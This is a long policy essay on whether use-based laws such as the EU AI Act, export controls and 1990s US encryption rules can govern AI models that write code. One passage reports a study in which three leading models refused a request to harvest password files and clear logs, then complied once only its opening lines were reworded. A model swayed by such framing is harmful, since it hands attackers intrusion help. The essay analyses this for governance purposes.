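# Can rules based on intended use govern AI systems that write code?

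## Why code is hard to classify by its use

Many laws on artificial intelligence are use-based, meaning that the duties they impose depend on what a product's maker intends it for or on what somebody actually does with it. For example, a program that ranks job applicants carries heavy duties, while similar software in a video game carries none. Use-based rules suit products that do one job. AI models that write computer code are harder to classify because the same code can help someone defend a computer or break into it.

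### How use-based rules work

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, ties many of its duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission lists CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and the automated examination of visa applications among the high-risk uses. From 2 December 2027, such systems will need risk assessments, good-quality data, activity logs, detailed documentation and human oversight before anyone can put them on the market. The Act sets no rules for AI in video games or spam filters. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* explains that the Act treats risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and that the rules tighten as the risk rises.

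Lawmakers have good reasons to like this. A use-based rule puts the paperwork where the harm would be and leaves everyone else alone. Its advocates, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report, also argue that it leaves model developers free to experiment without licences and thickets of technical standards. (Ball and Ramakrishnan are not persuaded, and would rather regulate the large AI companies as companies.)

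Rules about uses also tend to stay effective longer than rules about techniques. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from farming. EU law targeted crops that breeders had altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The law did not cover the resulting crops, which had the traits the producers wanted but may have been no safer.

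The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model, like the developer of a word processor, cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, and that regulators should look at high-risk applications instead. Wang and colleagues note that existing law similarly does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

Use-based rules can still apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on someone's access to work, credit or other services. Its definition of "decision" was so broad that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, since the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert. That looks more like a drafting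 fault than a fault of the whole approach. They also object that legislators have to name the risky uses in advance, which is harder to fix by redrafting because a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list.

When a rule has to apply, it is hard to tell which code will be used to break into other people's computers. That harmful use is easy to name, and most countries already punish it.

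### A product whose output is another tool

According to Wang and colleagues, engineers build a task-specific system from examples with known right answers, often together with the customer. Both sides know what the system is for, so both can foresee most of the harm. Developers train a general-purpose language model on a much less specific task, filling in words hidden in an enormous body of text. The model acquires abilities that are useful for children's stories, legal drafting and programming alike, and its developer need not know which of these a customer has in mind.

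A model that writes code adds another step between the AI system and the final use, because its output is itself a tool. A CV-sorting system produces a ranking, which is of little use outside hiring. A coding model turns a request in ordinary language into code that the person who asked can copy, change, publish, or give to someone else, who may run it much later in another country. Whoever runs the code determines its purpose, and the code need not record that purpose. Code is use-agnostic when reading it does not show whether its use will be lawful or harmful.

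Some code leaves little doubt about its intended use, such as a program that encrypts a hospital's files and displays a ransom demand. But the intended use of code that finds and tests weak points in software is usually unclear.

Software also lacks the physical steps that slow down other dangerous technologies. Wang and colleagues trace how a biological weapon would develop from an idea to data to a living organism to its release. Along the way, its maker needs materials and laboratories that other people control and can refuse to provide. Code needs little more than a computer, a network connection and a way past any defences the target has.

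Coding models now often work as agents that run the code they write. The provider can then see more of how the code is used, such as which machine it touched and what it did there, but not whether the machine's owner agreed. This makes authorized attacks hard to distinguish from criminal ones, because security firms hired to test a company's systems use much the same commands as criminal hackers.

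### Vulnerability, proof of concept, exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets somebody do what the software's security should prevent. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers deal with such flaws, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, and adds that the effect is sometimes just a demonstration that the flaw exists. A minimal demonstration is called a proof of concept. Researchers send these to software makers to convince them by showing the program fail, and to let them check later that the repair works.

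By CERT/CC's definition, a proof of concept is already an exploit, though a small and often unreliable one. Security specialists have tried to distinguish proofs of concept from other exploits more sharply in the scales they use to rate how urgent a flaw is. An older scale in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* is based on reliability. Proof-of-concept code may need substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker, whereas functional code works in most situations where the flaw is open to attack. The current version is based on whether anyone has reported an attack or whether tools that make attacks easier are available. A flaw can therefore move from the "proof of concept" level to "attacked" without any change to the published code.

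### One request, two readers

In an ordinary case, a volunteer maintains an open-source library, a package of code that anyone may read and reuse and that thousands of other programs include, and asks a model to find and fix its security flaws. The model returns a list of flaws, a corrected version and, for each flaw, a short test that makes the old version fail. All of this helps defend the library, but an attacker could also use it to learn what is wrong with every copy that nobody has updated.

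CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, which is one installed copy. The maintainer can repair the product in an afternoon, but each copy on other people's servers and phones stays vulnerable until its operator installs the new version. Until then, the tests for the flaw are also proofs of concept for attacking those copies. Keeping the tests private gives only limited protection, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which lines changed.

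Security researchers have long faced this problem. CERT/CC warns that announcing a flaw without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage. Many people who find flaws therefore practise coordinated disclosure, agreeing with the software's maker on when to announce them. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, they typically withhold critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow down anyone trying to develop an attack.

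The library is public, so an attacker can download it, make the same request, discard the fixes, and keep the information about the flaws.

The wording around a request is weak evidence of how the code will be used. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their opening lines. Both asked the model to search cloud storage for files that looked like passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. All three models refused one request and complied with the other. A single pair of prompts cannot establish a failure rate, but the weakness is general because anyone can claim any purpose.

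The task requested is more informative. Linder and colleagues had security experts grade requests by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Scanning private code for common flaws counts as a minimal contribution, and also writing an exploit for each flaw counts as a meaningful one. If the model also finds targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it has automated most of the attack. The maintainer's request falls somewhere between the scan and the exploit, where honest and dishonest users ask for the same thing.

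### What a rule can attach to

A legislature, a regulator or an AI company that wants to govern the maintainer's request has four kinds of fact to work with.

Rules can classify AI systems by intended use, as the AI Act largely does. But a coding assistant is intended for writing software, which both maintainers and attackers do, so its intended use doesn't distinguish between them.

A capability-based rule looks at what a product can do, or at a measurable proxy such as the length of an encryption key or the amount of computing used to train a model. Nobody has to guess at purposes, but the rule treats a maintainer and an attacker the same. Wang and colleagues would keep technical triggers as a last resort, for cases where rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the downsides.

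An end-user-based rule depends on who receives the product, judged by identity, nationality, employer, or permission to test a particular system. It could let the maintainer through and keep a stranger out, but only if somebody checks and the maintainer has credentials the checker recognises, which volunteers often lack.

Finally, the law can punish the break-in itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Punishing the act places almost no burden on lawful users and requires no prediction. But it works only if the police can find the culprit, and it comes after the damage.

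Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose placing duties on any company that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. This threshold would determine which companies must take care, but not which requests they should answer.

### The vocabulary of export control

Governments have long classified goods and software by danger to control exports, and rules for code use some of the same terms. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. Security engineers use the term more loosely for anything with both legitimate and harmful uses, which includes nearly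 every tool that finds flaws in software.

A control list names the items that need a licence. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out the ten categories of the American list, the Commerce Control List, which run from nuclear items to propulsion systems. The entries that matter most for code are under computers and under telecommunications and information security. The list is largely based on capability, because many entries describe what an item does or how well it performs.

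Some entries add the words "specially designed", which makes an item's origin relevant again. Under BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an item meets the test if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function that the entry controls. For parts and software, the test is broader but exempts many of the items it would otherwise cover, as BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain. Screws and bolts are always exempt, whatever their maker developed them for. A component or piece of software is also exempt if it matches one in ordinary, lightly controlled goods already in production, and BIS says the original design intent is then irrelevant. Even for aircraft parts, regulators found design history a poor guide once an item was in everyday trade.

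A licence exception under BIS's *Part 740* is a standing permission to ship an item that would otherwise need a licence, provided the exporter meets the stated conditions.

A catch-all control covers items that no list names. Under section 744.2 of the Export Administration Regulations (*Title 15*), an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item will go into certain nuclear activities, unless the destination is on a list of exempt countries. BIS also uses "catch-all" more narrowly, for a list entry that covers unnamed parts specially designed for a named item, but the nuclear rule is the better model for software that no list mentions. That rule depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. This can work for a firm shipping pumps to a customer with an address and an order history, but a company whose model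 answers coding requests from strangers knows far less.

### Four questions for any rule

The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to it. For code, deciding that requires answering four questions.

1. Which fact does the rule turn on?
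2. Who knows that fact when the rule applies?
3. How easily can someone fake it?
4. What do lawful users lose?

Rules based on intended use work well for CV-sorting software. The rule depends on whether the product ranks job applicants, and the vendor knows that before the first sale. A vendor could relabel the product as a general document sorter, but employers must still recognise it as a hiring tool to buy it. Lawful users pay for the compliance work, which may be expensive but does not stop them hiring.

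A rule about purpose is much harder to apply to the maintainer's request, because it depends on what somebody will later do with the answer. Only the person typing has any idea of that, and even an honest maintainer cannot know what others will do with the tests once they are public. A user can also fake a good purpose with one false sentence. If the provider reacts by refusing everyone, the maintainer goes without the fixes, while the attacker can turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

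## The EU AI Act and a coding assistant

Suppose a company sells businesses in the EU an assistant that writes programs on request. Whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply depends mostly on what the company tells customers the assistant is for, and much less on what the assistant can do.

### How the Act classifies a system

The Act applies only to AI systems. Article 3(1) describes these as machine-based systems with some autonomy, and its central requirement is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. A coding assistant meets this requirement, but many of the programs it writes do not.

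The next step is to identify the assistant's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) bases on the provider's own statements and documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, distinguish it from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. Hacking therefore doesn't become part of the assistant's purpose just because the provider expects some customers to use it to break into computers.

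Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers products, such as lifts and toys, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant law must require an outside body to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified what a safety component is. Features that only add convenience, automation or efficiency no longer count, unless their failure would endanger people's health and safety.

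Article 6(2) covers systems intended for one of the specific uses in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. It also says that human review of the output does not take a system out of Article 6(2), because the review does not change what the system is for.

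A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. For example, a program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job advert is exempt, but one that decides on the qualifications itself and then evaluates CVs against them is not. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as someone's likely performance at work. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reject the claim and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

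A provider's duties can also pass to another company. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. The original company then stops being the provider of that system.

### General tools and the incentive to exclude

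These steps are easy to apply to a product with one purpose. The Commission's draft adds a rule for general tools. If a provider's documents present a system as broadly usable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. This applies especially where the system could feasibly be used in these ways and the provider could foresee it.

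The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and warns that the standard may be hard to meet. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which relate to areas listed in Annex III.

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the May text remains the best evidence of how the Commission reads the Act.

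If the rule survives, providers will have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in writing. The seller of a coding assistant would avoid the duties that come with high-risk status by adding a paragraph to its usage policy and taking some care over its advertising. It would lose almost no sales, because few customers buy a coding tool to mark exams. The seller of a general chatbot with many customers in human resources would lose real business if it excluded high-risk uses.

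According to the Commission, a provider cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials, which an inspector can check by comparing the advertising with the terms. For many assistants, the inspector will be the Commission's AI Office, which since July has generally had sole charge of systems whose maker also developed the underlying model.

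But the inspector would only compare documents. The draft's general principles do not require the assistant to refuse requests for excluded uses, or the provider to check whether customers respect the exclusion. A provider could apparently keep its paperwork consistent, learn from its own usage data that employers were ranking applicants with the product, and stay out of the high-risk category.

Article 25(2), as the July amendment rewrote it, gives providers another reason to exclude high-risk uses. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer access for testing. The amendment also attached fines to these duties. However, a provider owes the customer none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed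 into a high-risk one.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement, so companies wanted the standards before the duties began. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

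Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding assistant is unlikely to stay exempt for long if its provider replaces the underlying model every few months.

### One assistant, three programs

A water company might use the same assistant for three jobs. The personnel department wants a script that ranks CVs, the engineers want control code for a pump, and the IT staff want a network scanner, a program that finds the machines on a network and the services they offer.

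If the provider sells the assistant only for writing software and consistently excludes the uses in Annex III, the assistant is not high-risk in any of the three cases, because it only writes code and does not itself rank applicants or run the pump. If the provider instead advertised it as a helper for every office task, with no exclusions, it would be high-risk under the draft even before the water company used it.

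Each generated program needs its own classification, starting with whether it is an AI system at all. That depends on whether the program infers its outputs, which does not require machine learning. The amended Act has a data rule for high-risk systems developed without model training. Its new list of technologies, which the bodies that assess AI systems use to describe their expertise, includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. Recital 12 excludes programs that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people, which describes most ordinary software.

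Read literally, the recital would not exclude a program whose rules the assistant wrote, because no person defined them. But the definition in Article 3(1) depends on what the system does when it runs, so a fixed formula is probably ordinary software regardless of who or what wrote it.

| Program | If it follows fixed rules | If it infers its outputs, for example with a trained model | The assistant, sold only for coding |
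|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking script | Not an AI system | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Pump control code | Not an AI system | High-risk if it has a safety role at a designated critical operator | Not high-risk |
| Network scanner | Not an AI system | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

Whether the high-risk rules apply to the CV script depends on whether it counts as an AI system. If it awards two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, then sorts the applicants by score, it does not count, and the high-risk rules do not apply, though the script can exclude someone from a job as effectively as a neural network can. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply. If the script instead sends each CV to a language model for a score, it becomes an AI system intended for selecting job applicants. The Commission gives rankings such as "top 5 candidates" as an example of a high-risk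 output, even when recruiters can override them. The exemption in Article 6(3) is unavailable because scoring people's suitability from their CVs is profiling. The water company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it had the system built and put it into service for its own use.

If the assistant works as an agent, it is harder to separate from the script, because it might choose the criteria, write a fixed-rule script, run it on a folder of CVs and return a shortlist. The Commission wants authorities to assess systems split up in this way as a whole, including agents whose linked steps together serve an intended high-risk purpose. On that reading, the assistant and the script form one high-risk system. The water company would probably be its provider under Article 25, because it gave the assistant a purpose that the seller had excluded.

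Suppose the code for the pump uses a trained model to run it when electricity is cheap. The Commission's draft treats this kind of optimisation as outside the safety category. Code that learns the normal pressure in a pipe and stops the pump before the pipe bursts would fall inside it, because it protects the installation and the people nearby. The draft gives a similar example, a pressure sensor in a system that monitors water pressure. The code that responds to electricity prices could arguably still count under the July amendment, which includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The draft is narrower because it requires a system in critical infrastructure to perform a protective function.

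To be high-risk in the Commission's reading, pump code must also be meant for an operator that a member state has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. Operators need not disclose this status to their suppliers, so a software firm might be unable to find out whether its pump controller is high-risk. The Commission suggests that suppliers could meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that operators could demand compliance in their contracts without saying why. In this example, the water company is writing code for itself, so it knows its own status.

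A pump manufacturer would face different rules, because EU machinery law covers pumps sold as machines. The July amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The scanner is the simplest case. Most scanners follow fixed rules, and even one that uses a trained model to decide where to look is not high-risk, because Annex III contains no such use. The closest category is critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components, and the Commission's draft excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's examples of such systems include decoys that lure attackers, tools that detect unauthorised access, and a tool that monitors an electricity grid's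 communication network for intruders.

### Why Annex III does not reach hacking

If an employee copied the scanner and ran it against a stranger's network, its classification would stay the same. None of the eight areas covers malicious hacking. The law-enforcement area covers uses of AI by authorities, such as judging the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending, but not uses by criminals.

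The Commission could not easily fill this gap by itself. It reviews the list every year and can add uses, but Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas. A general entry for hacking tools would therefore need new legislation. That entry would have little effect if it depended on intended purpose, because the seller of a tool for criminals could describe it as a security tester, and much of its documentation might be accurate.

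The Act's high-risk test relies on the intended purpose stated by the provider, which is the wrong fact for judging hacking. Whether a scan is lawful depends on whether the owner of the scanned machine agreed to it, and the classification doesn't consider that. The high-risk rules therefore place very little burden on lawful security workers and don't hinder attackers. The Act also has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but it identifies them partly by a threshold for training compute, not by intended use.

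### Who should carry the duties

Wang and colleagues give the best argument for regulating uses. They argue that general-purpose AI is a poor regulatory target because it is so general and adaptable. An assessor can check whether a CV-ranking system puts women lower than equally qualified men, because the applicants, the decision and the possible mistakes are all known. For a coding assistant, the assessor would have to choose among thousands of possible programs, and a pass on one would be weak evidence about the others. The water company knows which program it is running and whom it affects, so it makes sense for the company to have the duties.

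The usual objection to putting the Act's duties on companies further down the chain is that they can neither see nor fix what the model does. A water company that ranks CVs with a rented language model can compare results for men and women, but it usually cannot inspect the training data, retrain the model or stop the provider from replacing it. The Act partly accounts for this by requiring the original provider to share documentation and access. But if the provider has excluded the use in writing, that requirement no longer applies, and the customer has all the duties of a provider without a right to that help. Article 25(4) separately requires model suppliers and the makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help the supplier will give, but a supplier whose terms forbid the use can easily justify refusing to sign.

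The reply is weaker for generated code than for a rented model. The personnel department can open the script, see that it deducts points for career breaks and delete that line, but it cannot correct the assistant, which may write the same line for the next employer. Some of the duties therefore belong with the model's developer, even though the employer is better placed to judge the final ranking. It seems a mistake to let a short exclusion clause cancel the developer's duty to help.

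Both arguments assume that the customer wants the system to work properly and lawfully, which is reasonable for most employers. An attacker, though, already has the code he wants and has no interest in correcting it. He would ignore any duties that Article 25 moved to him. Only the assistant's provider can refuse the request, and the high-risk rules don't require it to.

In July, Parliament and the Council took a different approach to another kind of misuse by banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems intended for this. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, if they lack reasonable safeguards. Safeguards can include refusal training, output filters and abuse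 detection. A provider can therefore break the law without intending the harm, and excluding the use in its terms of service would probably not be enough. Users break it only if they use a system in order to make such material.

A similar rule for hacking would avoid the weakness of intended purpose, but it would be much harder to apply. Almost any capable coding model can foreseeably write a network scanner or a test for a security flaw, so the rule would depend on the provider's safeguards. Few people have a lawful need for intimate images of strangers, so a provider can block those requests broadly without affecting many legitimate users. The water company's IT staff, however, may need a scanner every week. Consent matters in both cases, but it is not visible in the output. Under the July regulation, providers of systems intended to make intimate images are expected to have a reliable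 way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The equivalent for a scanner would be proof that the owner of each machine had agreed to the scan, which the AI Act does not require.

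## US export controls on encryption in the 1990s

The AI Act classifies a coding assistant by the purpose its seller states. In the 1990s, US export controls on encryption software gave almost no weight to the exporter's purpose. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can read it. Officials controlled the software because of what it could do, then spent several years adding exceptions for buyers who clearly needed it.

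### From munition to commercial product

Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled encryption exports under the same rules as weapons. Its US Munitions List covered tanks, body armour and radar. It also covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). American agencies intercept foreign communications, and officials feared that good encryption would stop the agencies from reading the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

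On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control of civilian encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, whose export bureau later became BIS. A White House memorandum (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the US economy. Under the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), only encryption products specifically designed or adapted for military applications stayed on the Munitions List. The purpose a product was designed for therefore determined which department controlled its export, but mattered little after that.

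Clinton set the terms of the transfer to Commerce in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). The order required Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", not for any information it might convey. Encryption software therefore stayed under the controls even after its author published it, unlike most other software. The order also exempted encryption products from the rules that made Commerce consider whether comparable products were available abroad. Clinton's reasons were that exports could do harm even when comparable products were available abroad, and that a court could not examine the question without exposing secrets.

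The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, favored a capability-based rule. According to a State Department declaration quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the agency recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of the ideas it contained or what the exporter meant to convey.

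Purpose did matter for technical assistance. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the rule that carried out the order, required a licence for Americans to give foreigners such assistance "with the intent to aid" them in making controlled encryption abroad. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself establish that intent, even when foreigners were present. An intent test made more sense for lectures than for software, because regulators could run software to see what it did.

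The rules defined "export" broadly. Releasing software to a foreign national inside the United States counted as a "deemed export." For encryption, posting a program on a website that people abroad could reach also counted as an export, unless the author took precautions to keep them out.

### Key length

Almost any encryption can hide a message, so Commerce decided which products could be exported mainly by key length. An attacker with no better method has to try keys until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

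Under the December 1996 rule, software sold over the counter could pass review in seven working days if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of at most 40 bits. If it used public-key methods to agree on a key for a connection, those methods were limited to 512-bit keys. Public-key methods need much longer keys because there are faster ways to attack them than trying every key. After the review, the maker could sell the program abroad like other mass-market software. Stronger products generally needed a licence, unless an exception below applied.

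Exporters had to show that their software used 40-bit keys, which is easier to check than most facts about software. They phoned the Commerce Department for a test vector (a sample text and a key), encrypted the text with their product, and sent back the result, which showed whether the software used the approved cipher. The product also had to prevent users from changing the cipher or lengthening the key.

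Computers kept getting faster. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. The next step up was 56 bits, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in the 1970s for its own unclassified data. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second.

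| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

On average, a search finds the key halfway through, so the machine would normally have needed four or five days to find a DES key and found this one a little sooner by luck.

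The key-length limits made sense only if American agencies could read what the exported products encrypted. But any government or well-funded criminal could build a machine to break the same encryption. A fixed limit also goes out of date as hardware improves, as do the training-compute thresholds in some AI laws.

### Exceptions for banks

Commerce also made exceptions for particular buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), issued that September, let exporters sell products of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in listed countries after a single technical review. The banks could use the products for their own financial communications and dealings with customers, but customers could not use them to write to each other. Anyone can check whether a buyer is a bank, but it is much harder to check what the bank does with the software afterwards,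 and exporters were in a poor position to do so.

The same rule treated software differently if its design limited it to payments. Such a program accepted only tightly formatted fields and checked them, so people could not easily use it to send private messages. Exporters could ship it with any key length to all but seven countries, and the buyer did not have to be a bank.

This use-based rule works because the product restricts how it can be used. Makers of coding tools can sometimes do the same, for example with a tool that only repairs code and never runs it. A general coding model accepts any request in ordinary language, so it has no equivalent of the payment form.

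Later in 1998 the administration relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger products for insurers, foreign subsidiaries of US companies and some other buyers. Private individuals abroad, who had no trade association to ask on their behalf, mostly had to wait until 2000 for the stronger products.

### Promises of key recovery

The Clinton administration hoped to make these limits unnecessary with key recovery, a feature that let officials with legal authority read encrypted data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". Under the 1996 rule, an approved agent held the keys, or the information needed to reconstruct them, and had to hand them over within two hours of a lawful request. The Commerce Department wanted the name, birth date and social security number of everyone with access to the keys, along with either a clean criminal record and credit check or a security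 clearance. A product could not encrypt anything until its key was recoverable.

Companies could export encryption products with key recovery to all but seven countries after one review. From January 1997 to December 1998, the Commerce Department also let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan, with milestones, to develop or market recoverable products and reported their progress every six months. The department estimated that a plan took 40 hours to prepare and each report took eight.

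Permission to export 56-bit software depended on a company's promise about products it had not yet made. The promise was a bargaining tool. It did not cover whether the software would end up with a hospital or a smuggler, and a company could satisfy the paperwork without changing who received its software.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, argued in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that key recovery would set up a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards. It also argued that international communications would stay vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers had to design their products to fit the export rules. By the end of 1998 the administration was retreating from key recovery, and key recovery never became the international system that the 1996 plan envisaged.

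### A book, a disk and three lawsuits

Programmers write source code in languages that people can read, and other software translates it into object code, which a computer can run. Source code is therefore both a text and nearly a working program. Three Americans sued over whether the government could require a license to export it without violating the free speech protections of the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

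Phil Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that prints source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied that it did not control the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a defence article.

In March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. It also held the control constitutional, because the government was trying to keep encryption from foreign intelligence targets, not to suppress any idea on the disk. The court found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that typing or scanning the code from the book took more time and effort.

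The court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the code on the disk, and it did not consider whether the government could have controlled the book. It refused to weigh Karn's evidence that foreigners could already get the ciphers, because it regarded this as a foreign-policy matter for the President. It did note that foreign targets would have more products to choose from without the controls. This is a reasonable argument for controlling software that is already available elsewhere, because making software less convenient to get can reduce its use. But the practical difference between the book and the disk has since nearly disappeared, because a coding model can turn a printed description of a cipher into a working program.

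Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules controlled encryption but exempted one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle turned a hash function into a cipher in fewer than four printed pages of source code. The code omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything alone. The State Department still required an export licence for the code and for English instructions that described the same steps.

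Snuffle exposed a weakness in rules based on what software does. It was incomplete without a hash function, which was harmless by itself, but anyone could combine the two. Controlling only finished ciphers would let exporters ship the parts separately, while controlling the parts would require the government to license a good deal of ordinary mathematics.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. The majority found this restraint unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as "national security and foreign policy interests", they faced no deadline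 once an application reached the President, and no court could review their decision.

The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it left open whether object code is. Because the majority objected to the licensing procedure, its ruling leaves room for a control with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it.

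On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and in July 2003 the trial judge ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. Bernstein's account on cr.yp.to gives a related ground, ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide, and adds that the government had backed away from its regulations at the hearing. Because the 1999 opinion was withdrawn, it is not a binding precedent, though its reasoning is still worth reading.

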